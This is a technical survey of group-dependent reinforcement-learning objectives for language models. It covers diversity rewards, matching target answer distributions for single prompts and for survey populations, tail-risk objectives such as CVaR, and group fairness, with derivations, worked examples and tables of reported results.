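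Removing responses one at a time in *SPIRAL* would require the model to write more final answers to score each reduced set, and the result would be another noisy estimate. Averaging over sets that already have scores requires no additional answers or scoring.

Hamid and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with *SPIRAL* and with GRPO, using the same number of tokens per problem for both. *SPIRAL* performed up to 13.5% better when the models repeatedly combined their own attempts at test time. The two methods performed similarly when a majority vote replaced the combining step, which suggests that much of *SPIRAL*'s advantage comes from writing attempts that are useful to combine and from combining them well.

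### Dividing and multiplying

Unlike subtraction, dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the expected gradient. The standard deviation depends on y_i, so s₋ᵢ divided by it also depends on y_i, and its contribution to the gradient no longer averages to zero. With a noisy reward model, the division can also magnify differences that are mostly noise. DARLING and Poly-EPO both omit the division, and DARLING's results show how much this can matter. Centring leave-one-out credits causes a separate problem because, as with pass@k, it trains for sets of k − 1 responses.

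Rewarding each response with its quality times its own diversity, as DARLING does, also does not follow the gradient of the average product. Suppose strategy A is always right, strategy B is always wrong, and the model uses A with probability a. The average of quality times diversity is a(1 − a), which is highest when half the answers are wrong. Its first variation is 1 − a for a right answer and a for a wrong one, because a wrong answer makes the right ones more distinctive. DARLING's reward is 1 − a for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Apart from a small effect of centring, its update follows the gradient of a − a²/2, which keeps rising until every answer is right.

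The departure from the set gradient is useful here because an added bonus can encourage a promising strategy that hasn't yet succeeded. Orney and colleagues correctly object that a per-response product never does this. The bonus can do so only if its weight is high enough. With a weight of 0.5 and a bonus between 0 and 1, a wrong answer can't get a positive advantage once the success rate exceeds 0.5.

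Poly-EPO has no such limit, but its objective can favour wrong answers permanently. Four correct responses with the same strategy score 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. Replacing one of them with a wrong response that uses a new strategy raises the score to 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375. If a problem has only one correct strategy and every wrong response uses a different one, the expected score is a − 3a²/4, where a is the success rate. This is highest at a = 2/3, so the best policy is wrong a third of the time. The conflict fades when a problem has many correct strategies, because a set of responses can then be fully correct and fully varied. In the mathematics experiments, Poly-EPO's majority-vote accuracy was equal to or better than GRPO's, even though its answers were more scattered.

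## Matching a target distribution, at one prompt and across a population

Sometimes the goal is to produce answers in set proportions, rather than the best answer or the most varied ones. A simulated coin should land heads as often as the prompt specifies, and simulated survey respondents should choose each answer as often as real ones did. As in the earlier story example, the target can apply to each prompt's answers or only to the answers pooled across prompts.

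Let P_x(a) be the probability that a response to prompt x gives answer a, let P̄(a) be its average over prompts, and let q(a) be the target share. Using squared distance, the two objectives to minimise are

```
target at each prompt:   E_x Σ_a ( P_x(a) − q(a) )²

target for the pool:     Σ_a ( P̄(a) − q(a) )²
```

The per-prompt objective is within-prompt and the pooled one is cross-prompt. The difference between them is E_x Σ_a (P_x(a) − P̄(a))², which measures how much the answers vary from prompt to prompt. The per-prompt objective penalises this variation and the pooled objective ignores it. (If each prompt has its own target, q_x replaces q in the first line, and the objective is still within-prompt.)

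### A target at each prompt

Language models can often describe a distribution they can't sample from. In *Sample What You Say*, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model put a probability of 0.678 on heads when told that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005.

The paper measures the error with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). This is the largest gap that any test function of limited size can show between its averages under two distributions. The function that attains the largest gap is the *witness function*. "Limited size" depends on a choice of similarity between answers. If similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the result is simple:

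```
MMD²(P, q) = Σ_a ( P(a) − q(a) )²

witness at a:  proportional to P(a) − q(a)
```

The witness is positive for answers that the model gives too often and negative for those it gives too rarely. The first variation of −MMD² is 2(q(a) − P(a)), so the reward for an answer is minus twice its excess probability. The *witness advantage* estimates this from a rollout group of G responses:

```
A_i = 2 ( q(a_i) − share of the other G − 1 responses that give a_i )
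```

Suppose the target is 25% heads, and three of four draws are heads. For each head, two of the other three draws are also heads, so its advantage is 2(0.25 − 0.67) = −0.83. For the one tail, no other draw is tails, so its advantage is 2(0.75 − 0) = 1.5.

| | Each head | The tail |
|---|---|---|
| Target share | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Share among the other three draws | 0.67 | 0 |
| Witness advantage | −0.83 | 1.50 |
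| Witness advantage after centring | −0.58 | 1.75 |
| One score for the whole group, after centring | 0 | 0 |

If the response itself is included, heads make up 3/4 of the draws and tails 1/4, and the advantages become −1 and +1. Including it pushes the model to concentrate on fewer answers, on average over many groups.

### One score for the whole group

The last row of the table uses the most obvious reward, the negative of the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The distance here is 0.5, so every draw gets a reward of −0.5. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which is also −0.5, so every draw's advantage is zero. In a ten-step pilot run with this reward, the gradient was zero at every step.

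A possible fix is to sample several groups of responses for the same prompt, score each group and subtract the average score. *Sample What You Say* tried this with 256 responses in four subgroups of 64. The gradient is no longer zero, but it is the gradient of a different objective, the expected distance between the target and a *sample* of 64 responses. A model can sometimes do better on this objective by being more predictable than the target, as with the finite-sample scores described earlier.

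Suppose one answer has a target share of 90% and 64 rare answers divide the remaining 10% equally. A model that samples exactly from this target has an expected distance of 0.106 in groups of 64. A model that always gives the common answer has a distance of exactly 0.1, so it gets the better group score. Leave-one-out credit wouldn't help, since it optimizes the same objective.

Training with the subgroup score left the median distance on most training targets at 0.55, the same as for the untrained model. But it removed about 30% of the error on kinds of distribution absent from training, compared with 34% for the witness advantage in the same set of runs, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

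Another simplification keeps only the sign of the witness advantage. This worked about as well as the full advantage, except when a target had many rare answers. In a group of 64, a rare answer looks too common if it appears among the other 63 responses and too rare if it doesn't, so the sign is the same whether its target share is 0.001 or 0.01. An answer with a target of 0.001 therefore keeps a positive expected advantage until the model gives it about 1.1% of the time. On these long-tailed targets, the final median distance was 0.60 with the sign alone and 0.10 with the full advantage.

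### What centring adds

Before centring, the witness advantage gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. As with diversity rewards, subtracting the group mean weakens the penalty for repetition more than the rest of the reward. The average update becomes

```
(G − 1)/G · ( gradient of −MMD² )  +  1/G · ( gradient of the probability that two samples agree )
```

The extra term rewards repetition. *Sample What You Say* works out where this leads if the model can reach any distribution. For the coin with a target of 25% heads, the formula gives:

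| Group size | Share of heads after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 0% |
| 4 | 12.5% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 16 | 23.2% |
| 64 | 24.6% |

The shift is serious for small groups, but at the paper's training group size of 64, it is at most 0.016 in total variation for any target.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, for rewards that depend on the rest of the group. To match a distribution, they reward a response with twice the target share of its answer, minus the share of the other responses that give the same answer. The average of this reward is the objective plus a constant, but the first variation of that average subtracts *twice* the share. Training on the reward directly, without a group baseline, would take the coin to 0% heads.

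In groups of two, centring removes the penalty for repetition, because both answers receive it if they match and neither does if they differ. This leaves only the target shares in the reward, so the model learns to give the most common answer every time. Gao and colleagues predicted this before training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey answers by country. GRPO with two samples per question raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49. Their estimator, Team-GRPO, which credits each response with the change it makes to the group's mean reward, lowered the error to 0.08.

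They also derive a simpler repair for groups of three or more. For the witness advantage, it multiplies the observed share by (G − 1)/(G − 2) before centring. In groups of four, the advantage is then 2q(a) minus *three* times the share among the other responses, and the coin's target is again 25% heads.

### How well the witness advantage works

With the witness advantage, the coin's probability of heads fell from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still about eight times the target of 0.005.

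The wider results use *excess error*, which is the total variation distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would have with the same number of draws. The table gives medians for *Sample What You Say*, and its first two rows exclude the long-tailed targets. The last two rows give accuracy on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and IFEval, which tests instruction following.

| | Untrained | Supervised training | Witness advantage |
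|---|---|---|---|
| Excess error, training targets | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Excess error, new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| Excess error, new families of distribution | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

Supervised training minimises the cross-entropy between the model's answer probabilities and the target. It did better than reinforcement learning on both the training targets and new parameters, but it badly damaged the model's other abilities. Some of that damage comes from training without a KL penalty and at five times the learning rate, so the table doesn't show that reinforcement learning inherently does less damage.

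Supervised training is also the simpler choice when the model answers without reasoning first, since the software can then read the answer probabilities directly.

An entropy bonus raised the excess error on the training targets from 0.477 to 0.663. A target distribution can be less random than the model's existing output distribution, as in the coin example.

In a separate experiment on urn draws and national opinion distributions, training removed 80–92% of the excess error on held-out prompts that stated the proportions. When the prompts omitted the proportions and the model had to infer them, training removed 56–69%. The model's MMLU score fell by 2.1 points in this run.

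### Other distances

*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) compares training on squared distance with training on three of the divergences described earlier, now measured between the target shares and the model's. The table applies the paper's formulas to the coin when the model's shares are 75% heads and 25% tails and the target is 25% heads and 75% tails.

| Distance | Reward for answer a | Heads | Tails |
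|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared distance | q − P | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Forward KL | q/P − 1 | −0.67 | 2.00 |
| Reverse KL | log(q/P) | −1.10 | 1.10 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ log((q + P)/(2P)) | −0.20 | 0.35 |

In theory, forward KL again gives very large rewards to answers that have nearly disappeared. But the reward is computed with the observed share in place of P, and in a group of 16 that share is at least 1/16 for any answer that appears. With a target share of 20%, the forward KL reward therefore can't exceed 2.2.

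Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems in five natural languages and coding problems in five programming languages. The target was either an equal share for all five languages or an equal share for three and none for the other two. Reverse KL gave the closest match in five of the six combinations of dataset and target, and squared distance gave the worst in four. On a simpler task with no wrong options, forward KL was best, so the ranking probably depends on what else the model is learning. Matching the target also lowered pass@1 by 1.2 to 8.5 points compared with a reward for correctness alone.

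None of the four rewards can restore a language that no longer appears in the samples. If all 16 responses are in Spanish, the distributional reward has no effect after centring.

### A target for the pool

Now suppose that each prompt describes a different person and asks the same survey question, and that only the combined answers have a target. With D(x) as the frequency of prompt x, the objective and its first variation are

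```
P̄(a) = Σ_x D(x) P_x(a)

F = −½ Σ_a ( P̄(a) − q(a) )²

f(x, y) = (1/D(x)) · D(x) · ( q(a) − P̄(a) ) = q(a) − P̄(a),   a = the answer in response y
```

Kulkarni and colleagues give the same reward for this case, except that the observed share comes from all B × G responses in the batch instead of one group. Their experiments use the per-prompt version.

The reward no longer depends on the prompt x. If 70% of the pooled answers are "yes" and the target is 50%, every "yes" gets a reward of −0.2 and every "no" gets +0.2, regardless of which person the prompt describes. The objective therefore can't determine which people should answer "yes" and which should answer "no".

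Suppose half the personas are urban and half are rural. In the real survey, 80% of urban and 20% of rural respondents said yes, so the overall share is 50%. The last two columns give the average squared distance at each prompt, first from an even split, then from the real answers of the persona's group.

| Policy | Urban "yes" | Rural "yes" | Pooled squared distance | Distance from an even split | Distance from each group's answers |
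|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every persona splits evenly | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Urban always yes, rural always no | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Urban always no, rural always yes | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 1.28 |
| Same as the survey | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

All four policies match the pooled target perfectly, including the one that has the two groups backwards. Once training reaches any of them, every reward is zero, so nothing moves the model to another. Giving every persona the pooled target wouldn't solve this, because it would penalise the correct answers in the last row.

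### What settles the rest

More than one policy can match the same target distribution, and the original model often determines which one results. A KL penalty makes this explicit. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses one in a general per-prompt framework, where the loss depends only on the distribution of answers. A per-prompt target doesn't specify which texts lead to each answer, but the penalty makes the objective strictly convex, so there is only one optimum.

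The same argument works for a pooled target. Among all policies that match the target exactly, the one with the smallest average KL divergence from the reference model has the form

```
π(y|x) proportional to π_ref(y|x) · w(a),   a = the answer in response y
```

The weights w(a) are the same for every prompt. Suppose the reference model outputs "yes" for 90% of urban and 50% of rural personas, which gives a pooled share of 70%. To bring the pooled share to 50%, the odds of "yes" must fall by a factor of three in both groups. The urban odds go from 9 to 3, or 75%, and the rural odds from 1 to 1/3, or 25%. If the reference model had output "yes" 70% of the time for everyone, the result would be 50% for everyone. Matching the pooled target therefore corrects the overall share, but the difference between the groups still depends on the reference model's original probabilities for each group.

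Reweighting a model in this way predates GRPO. Khalifa and colleagues used the same principle in 2020 in their method, distributional control. They looked for the distribution closest to the original model, in KL divergence, that had the required share of texts with each feature. The formula for this distribution multiplies the original probability of each text by the exponential of a weighted sum of the text's features. They then trained a second model to imitate it. If the only constraint is that half of all biographies describe women, those women's professions keep the distribution they had in the original model.

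### Simulating surveys

Recent work on survey simulation differs widely in which distribution it matches, and the wording of the prompt can determine whether the objective is within-prompt or cross-prompt. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives the model a question with no description of a respondent and trains it toward the national distribution of answers. This objective is within-prompt because each question is a single prompt with its own target, even though the target covers a whole population. On unseen questions from OpinionQA, a collection of US opinion polls, the trained model's average Wasserstein distance (how far probability has to move along the answer scale) was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the untrained model across the whole dataset. Training on a different dataset, from the game show *Family Feud*, somewhat reduced the model's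 creative ability.

Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, match only the pooled answers, without training the model. They prompt it to play up to 300 varied characters and use regression to find a weight for each. Over 14 US surveys, the mean squared error on held-out questions averaged 0.014, against 0.025 for the better of two baselines. They note that more than one weighted set of characters can fit the same population. In one test, characters generated for the United States and reweighted to fit Hong Kong gave a lower overall error than characters generated for Hong Kong, although the Hong Kong characters did better on questions where the two populations differed most. Having more than one possible set is harmless when estimating a total, but it would be a mistake to read the individual characters as descriptions of real people.

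Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, use finer targets. Each prompt describes one respondent by up to 12 attributes, and each demographic group has a target for each question. To reward an answer, they pick one of the respondent's groups at random and subtract the model's share of that answer in the group from the human share. The model's shares are running estimates. For answers on an ordered scale, the reward uses cumulative shares. The objective is cross-prompt because a group contains many respondents, each with their own prompt. They also add a reward for predicting the respondent's own answer, which can't be derived from the frequencies alone.

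The table shows their results with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on new respondents. Distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over questions and groups. The last column is the correlation between each group's difference from the overall answer in the model and the same difference in the survey.

| Method | Accuracy | Distance | Correlation of group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution for every respondent | 46.4% | 0.007 | 0.00 |
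| Untrained model | 39.9% | 0.169 | 0.22 |
| Supervised matching of distributions | 47.2% | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| Reward for accuracy | 51.6% | 0.104 | 0.30 |
| Reward for accuracy and group shares | 52.4% | 0.068 | 0.33 |

Ignoring demographics entirely gives the smallest distance, even though distance is measured group by group. Most groups presumably answer much like the whole population, so a model can score well without learning how they differ. Supervised matching came close to doing this. The combined reward fit less well than supervised matching but reproduced the differences between groups best. On unseen questions, the combined reward had a smaller advantage over the accuracy reward, with a distance 14.6% lower but slightly lower accuracy.

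Group targets still leave combinations of groups undetermined. If half of men, half of women, half of the young and half of the old say yes, every combination of sex and age might split evenly, or all the young men and old women might say yes and everyone else no.

A separate target for every combination of attributes would remove this freedom, but few respondents share any one combination, so the targets are noisy. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, show this problem with a baseline that uses the small training sample itself as the prediction. The sample's average Wasserstein distance from the full survey was 0.135, and fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to match the sample only reduced this to 0.121.

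Their method adds a second stage that estimates how answers shift when one attribute changes, say from rural to urban, using every pair of backgrounds that differ only in that attribute. This lowered the distance to 0.106, and they estimate that it reduces the real survey data needed by 53–69%. It assumes that changing one attribute has the same effect whatever the others are, which is doubtful for attributes such as religion and party.

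Correcting a model's output takes less computation than training the model. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, ask a model how one demographic group at a time would answer survey questions, then fit a regression from the model's stated or sampled answer shares to the real ones. Agreement with the surveys improved by 16.3% on average, but got worse for some groups.

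## Tail risk

A model with a high average reward can still produce a few terrible responses, because one toxic reply in a hundred barely changes the average and good replies can offset it. Unlike max@k, which counts only the best of k responses, a tail-risk objective counts only the worst responses.

### The quantile and the mean of the tail

The *α-quantile* of the rewards, q_α, is the smallest value z such that at least a fraction α of rewards are z or lower. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst fraction α of responses, equals the average of all quantiles up to α:

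```
q_α    = smallest z with P(R ≤ z) ≥ α

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫ q_u du,   u from 0 to α
```

At α = 1, CVaR is the average reward. As α shrinks, it approaches the lowest reward that the policy can produce.

A common shortcut for computing CVaR averages all rewards no higher than q_α, but this is wrong if many responses tie at the quantile. Suppose 90% of responses earn 1, the rest earn 0, and α = 0.2. Half of the worst fifth earn 0, so CVaR is 0.5. But the quantile is 1, so the shortcut averages all the rewards and gives 0.9.

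CVaR fails the mixing test because a mixture of two policies can have a lower CVaR than the average of their CVaRs. Suppose one policy always earns 10 on a prompt and another always earns 0. At α = 0.5 their CVaRs are 10 and 0, which average 5. Half of their equal mixture's outputs earn 0, and CVaR averages only that worst half, so the mixture's CVaR is 0. A mixture's CVaR is never higher than the weighted average of the two CVaRs, so CVaR is convex in the policy, and training to maximise it can get stuck at a local optimum.

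With 0/1 rewards, CVaR is also flat over a wide range of success rates. At α = 0.2, it stays at 0 until the success rate passes 0.8, so it gives a weak model no signal.

### One tail per prompt or one for all prompts

Two different objectives share the name CVaR:

```
per prompt:  E_x[ CVaR_α of r(x, y) at prompt x ]

pooled:      CVaR_α of r(x, y) over all prompts and responses
```

The first is within-prompt and the second is cross-prompt. The table compares them at α = 0.5 for two equally frequent prompts.

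| Rewards at prompt A | Rewards at prompt B | Average reward | Per-prompt CVaR | Pooled CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10 | Always 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 or 0, equally often | 10 or 0, equally often | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 12 | Always 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Always 10 | Always 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

In the first row, neither prompt has any spread, so the per-prompt CVaRs are 10 and 0, and their average is 5. The worst half of all responses are the responses to prompt B, so the pooled CVaR is 0. Here pooled CVaR equals the mean for the worse prompt, so it behaves much like an objective for the worst-off group.

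Raising A's reward from 10 to 12 does not change the pooled CVaR when B's reward is 0. If B's reward were always 20, A would be the tail, and the same change would raise the pooled CVaR by 2. The pooled version therefore fails the separability test.

A tail-risk objective can be applied to each prompt separately, which protects each user from an unusually bad response, or to outputs pooled across prompts, which targets the worst outputs wherever they occur. But the pooled tail can consist mostly of outputs for prompts on which no response scores well.

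### The threshold form and the gradient

The threshold form of CVaR, due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, is linear in the policy once η is fixed:

```
CVaR_α = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[ max(η − r, 0) ] }
```

The pooled version uses one threshold for all prompts, while the per-prompt version uses a separate one for each. In the first row of the table, the best thresholds are 10 for A and 0 for B. Since separate thresholds can always do at least as well as a shared one, the pooled CVaR is never higher than the average of the per-prompt CVaRs.

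The derivative with respect to η is 1 − P(r < η)/α, which is zero at the α-quantile if no rewards tie there. A small shift of the threshold therefore has no first-order effect, and the gradient can treat it as a constant:

```
∇CVaR_α = (1/α) E[ min(r − q, 0) ∇log π(y|x) ]
```

In the per-prompt version, q is the quantile of that prompt's rewards, and in the pooled version it is the quantile of all rewards. Responses with rewards above q get a multiplier of zero, and those with rewards below q get a negative multiplier whose magnitude grows with the shortfall.

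The formula subtracts q only for tail responses, so q is not an optional baseline. Suppose α = 0.3 and ten responses to one prompt earn rewards of 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10. The estimated quantile is then 4. The table shows the correct multipliers, without the factor 1/α, alongside those obtained by keeping only the three worst responses and centring their rewards.

| Reward | r − q | Centred within the tail |
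|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1.67 |
| 3 | −1 | +0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | +1.33 |
| 6 or more | 0 | 0 |

Centring makes a response with reward 4 more probable, although seven of the ten responses are better. It removes much of the incentive to leave the tail, and would remove all of that incentive if every tail response earned the same reward.

A KL penalty inside the reward also needs more care here. In their work on risk-conditioned fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues show that differentiating the penalty itself adds a multiplier of −β/α for responses below the threshold. Under average reward, the corresponding term averages to zero because it applies to every response, but here it applies only to the tail and generally doesn't cancel.

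### Too few samples in the tail

At α = 0.05, a group of eight responses contains 0.4 tail responses on average, and 66% of groups contain none. The next table assumes rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, so the true quantile is 5 and the true CVaR is 2.5. The plug-in estimate averages the lowest 5% of the group, rounded up to a whole number of responses.

| Group size | Expected tail responses | Groups with none | Average plug-in estimate | Responses with a non-zero multiplier |
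|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 66% | 11.1 | 0 |
| 32 | 1.6 | 19% | 4.5 | 1 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 4% | 3.8 | 3 |
| 160 | 8 | 0.03% | 2.8 | 7 |

The last column is zero for groups of eight because the estimated quantile is then the lowest reward in the group. The response with that reward has r − q = 0 and the others are above the quantile, so the group never produces an update.

If each response's quantile is estimated from the other seven, the lowest response again gets a nonzero multiplier, equal to its shortfall from the second lowest. This is the leave-one-out credit for max@k, applied to the minimum instead of the maximum. It optimizes the expected reward of the worst of eight responses, which is a reasonable objective but not CVaR at 0.05.

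Larger groups reduce the bias but don't remove it. With 0/1 rewards, CVaR is the larger of 1 − (1 − p)/α and 0, which isn't a polynomial in p, so no fixed group size allows an unbiased estimate. The plug-in estimate is too optimistic on average because it uses the threshold that looks best on the sample. *Solving Bayesian Risk Optimization via Nested Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (2020) proves for a related simulation problem that the bias of a CVaR gradient estimate vanishes as the sample size grows. At α = 0.05, getting 20 tail responses takes 400 responses per prompt.

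Pooling rewards across prompts requires far fewer responses. At α = 0.05, a batch of 128 prompts with one response each contains 6.4 tail responses on average. The resulting estimate of the pooled objective has only a small bias, which comes from estimating one quantile. If the goal is the per-prompt objective, the shared threshold is wrong for most prompts, and more data doesn't reduce that error.

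**Importance sampling** draws responses from a distribution that produces bad ones more often, then weights each by its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the sampler. If the sampler raised the tail's share of responses from 5% to 50%, a group of eight would contain four tail responses on average, with weights averaging 0.1. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (2014), which writes the CVaR gradient as an average over the tail, notes that its estimator allows importance sampling.

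Importance sampling adds no bias if the threshold is right, the weights are exact, and the sampler can produce every tail response. But the weight of a long response is a product of many token ratios and can be extreme, and capping it introduces bias. In the pooled version, a developer can instead draw hard prompts more often. The weights that correct for this depend only on known prompt frequencies, but leaving them out changes which responses count as the tail.

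Liu and colleagues use a network to predict the threshold from the prompt and α, so they don't need to estimate a quantile from each group. At α = 0.05, each response above the predicted threshold moves it up by one unit and each response below moves it down by 19, so it settles where 5% of responses are below it. Even with one response, the policy gradient is unbiased for the threshold objective at the network's current threshold. If that threshold is wrong, the objective is lower than the true CVaR.

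The noise remains, because few responses are in the tail and each has a multiplier scaled by 1/α. The upper bound on the squared error grows as 1/α² when α is small. If the threshold is accurate, the squared error itself probably grows at a rate closer to 1/α, since fewer responses then have a large multiplier.

### Training on the worst responses in a batch

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, trained models to continue movie reviews positively and toxic comments without toxicity. Their method, RA-RLHF, samples one response to each of 128 prompts, ranks all 128 responses together by reward (including the KL penalty), and runs PPO on the lowest-ranked ones. Their public code adapts the PPO implementation in Hugging Face's TRL library.

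The method uses the full batch for the first 30 iterations, so that the model also learns from successes, and then gradually drops the best responses. For movie reviews, α was 0.4, and the number of responses kept per batch fell to its final value of 52 only in about the last 10 of 194 iterations.

Liu and colleagues describe RA-RLHF as maximising the average of per-prompt CVaRs, but it uses only one response per prompt, which is too few to identify each prompt's tail. It ranks responses across prompts, so its target is the pooled CVaR. The update only approximates the gradient of that objective, because PPO subtracts a critic's prediction instead of the quantile and then centres the advantages. This is a harmless baseline when all of a prompt's responses are in the tail, but when only some are, it weakens the incentive to leave the tail, as in the example above.

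The table shows the two experiments with both mean and tail results, each from a single run. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a fixed set of positive or non-toxic texts, so lower is better.

| Task and model | Training | Average reward | Reward on the worst prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, GPT-J 6B | Ordinary PPO | 1.01 | −1.51 | 22.1 |
| Movie reviews, GPT-J 6B | RA-RLHF | 1.24 | −1.11 | 23.0 |
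| Toxic web text, GPT-2 | Ordinary PPO | 4.29 | 2.44 | 147.3 |
| Toxic web text, GPT-2 | RA-RLHF | 4.58 | 2.83 | 155.2 |

Both the tail and the mean improved. With GPT-2 on movie reviews, the tail reward rose from −1.16 to −0.44 over three seeds, though the standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.51. On a second toxicity dataset, it rose from 1.69 to 2.06, with much smaller standard deviations.

"Worst prompts" here means those whose text scored worst before the model added anything. The measure averages reward over a fixed set of prompts, so it is a linear objective and neither version of CVaR.

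Ordinary PPO maximizes average reward, so a risk-averse method should not beat it on that measure unless the ordinary run stopped short of its optimum or RA-RLHF moved further from the reference model. RA-RLHF's higher perplexity fits the second explanation. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 on movie reviews also raised average reward (from 1.57 to 1.76) and perplexity (from 46.3 to 48.6). The results support spending more updates on hard prompts, but ordinary training that oversamples those prompts might work equally well.

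### One policy for many risk levels

Liu and colleagues optimise the per-prompt version and give the policy α as an input, so a user can choose the level of caution after training. Each step uses eight prompts with 32 responses each and draws α from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At α = 0.1, about three of a prompt's 32 responses are in the tail. For evaluation, they sample 64 responses per prompt and average the lowest scores.

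The table gives results for Pythia-70M, a very small model, on a safety task and on movie reviews. The paper doesn't report the plain mean, and the worst 80% is the closest substitute.

| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| RA-RLHF, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
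| Risk-conditioned, α matched to the column | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Taken at face value, the results show that a small α lowers average quality somewhat on movie reviews but not on safety, and that a single adjustable policy does about as well as separately trained ones. The paper's method, when trained separately for each α, mostly beat RA-RLHF, which the paper attributes to the threshold form. But the evaluation uses per-prompt CVaR, which RA-RLHF doesn't target, so the choice of objective may explain the difference.

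The reported numbers have problems. On movie reviews, the policy trained with α = 0.9 averages 0.69 on the worst 39 of 64 responses and 0.89 on the worst 52. The 13 responses in between would have to average 1.49, but the reward is a probability and can't exceed 1. On the safety task, all 20 results for the fixed-α RA-RLHF policies are exactly 0.05 higher with a 2.8-billion-parameter model than with a 70-million-parameter one. Independent training runs would not normally differ by a constant. Until someone explains these patterns, the experiment is weak evidence about the trade-off between tail and mean reward.

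### Entropic risk

Entropic risk penalises bad outcomes without a quantile:

```
−(1/b) log E[ exp(−b r) ],   b > 0
```

For small b it is close to the mean minus b/2 times the variance, and for large b it approaches the lowest reward. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) contrasts CVaR, which is non-linear because of its quantile, with entropic risk, the logarithm of a single expectation that is linear in the policy. The first variation is smooth and gives every response some weight:

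```
f(y) = −exp(−b r(y)) / ( b E[ exp(−b r) ] )
```

Pooled entropic risk is an increasing function of the average of −exp(−b r), so training on −exp(−b r) as a fixed reward preserves its ranking of policies. Its formula is cross-prompt, but like the logarithm of the overall mean reward, it needs only one response per prompt and no threshold. The average of per-prompt entropic risks doesn't reduce to a fixed reward in this way. Each prompt's gradient is divided by that prompt's own expectation of exp(−b r), and estimating that expectation with a group average makes the gradient estimate biased.

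Entropic risk is smooth, but it is still hard to estimate from a small sample. Suppose one response in 1,000 earns −10 and the rest earn 0. With b = 1, the entropic risk is −3.14, and the rare response contributes 96% of the expectation inside the logarithm. A group of eight responses misses it 99% of the time, and the estimate is then 0. CVaR at α = 0.05 is only −0.2, because it averages the −10 response with 49 that earn 0. Entropic risk also depends on the reward's scale, so multiplying all rewards by ten can change which policy is best, whereas it only multiplies CVaR by ten.

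## Group fairness across prompts

Pooled CVaR raises the lowest rewards regardless of who receives them. Group fairness compares what different people receive. For a language model, *demographic parity* means that the average outcome is the same over prompts from, or about, each group:

```
m_A = E[ r(x, y) | x in group A ]

demographic parity:   m_A = m_B
```

The group can be that of the user who writes the prompt or of a person it describes, such as a loan applicant. The outcome r can be a decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, or a score for the quality of an answer. (For graded outcomes, a stricter version compares whole distributions, not just means.)

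Group fairness is a property of a model's decisions across many prompts, so no single response can be fair or unfair in this sense. If a model approves 60% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B, any one of those approvals could also have come from a model with equal rates. *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (2024) points out that a prompt therefore can't contain an example of group fairness for the model to copy. When PaLM 2 S, a Google model, classified online comments by toxicity, it flagged harmless comments about Muslims as toxic 1.89 times as often as harmless comments about Christians. Adding a request to be fair either left the ratio high or made the model less accurate.

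Instructions can work better when they are chosen by their effect on whole groups. In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024) had a language model repeatedly rewrite an instruction and showed it how often earlier versions selected men and women. On a census task of predicting high incomes, the ratio of the lower selection rate to the higher rose from 0.78 to 0.94 for Llama 3 8B, with no loss of accuracy. These results probably overstate the improvement, because the researchers used parity on the test data to choose among instructions.

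### Matched pairs

Another approach compares two prompts that differ only in a demographic detail, such as "I am a boy" and "I am a girl". Matched-pair fairness requires similar outcomes within every pair, while demographic parity compares only the group averages. Neither implies the other:

| Situation | Squared gap between group means | Average squared gap within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Men score 0.2 higher on engineering questions, women 0.2 higher on nursing questions, equally many of each | 0 | 0.04 |
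| The model ignores gender but scores 0.2 lower on the questions that one group usually asks | 0.04 | 0 |

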